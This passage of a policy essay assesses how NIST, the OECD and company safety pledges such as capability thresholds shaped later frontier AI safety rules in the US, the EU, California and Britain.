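The other reading is that work on trustworthy AI supplied the institutions and methods that later rules used. This is right about American institutions, at least until 2025. Biden's order gave much of its technical work to NIST, including guidelines for red-team tests and a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, and the US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST. The order also told NIST to help make testing environments available, which three of the four AI safety organisations had requested in 2019. California asks developers to explain in their frameworks how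 they incorporate national and international standards, so the work of NIST and the standards committees can enter a safety law. The Hiroshima code also relies on an existing institution, the OECD, for its reporting system.

The case is weaker for methods. Anthropic published a policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, before Biden's order. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The EU's risk tiers closely resemble these promises. The accord's combination of internal controls, auditors and a board committee looks more like bank risk management than a list of attributes. In September 2026 leading developers were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026)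 traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body similar to the American financial industry's self-regulator.

Britain's institute grew from a taskforce on frontier models, not from an agency that had spent years defining trustworthiness, yet it was testing models at least as early as its American counterpart. So an agency like NIST was useful but probably not necessary for this work. The comparison is imperfect because the British could use research and technical standards from elsewhere, including NIST's. In the June 2026 order, the White House gave the main decision about frontier models to an intelligence agency and left NIST in an advisory role, so NIST's place in American frontier AI safety was no longer secure.
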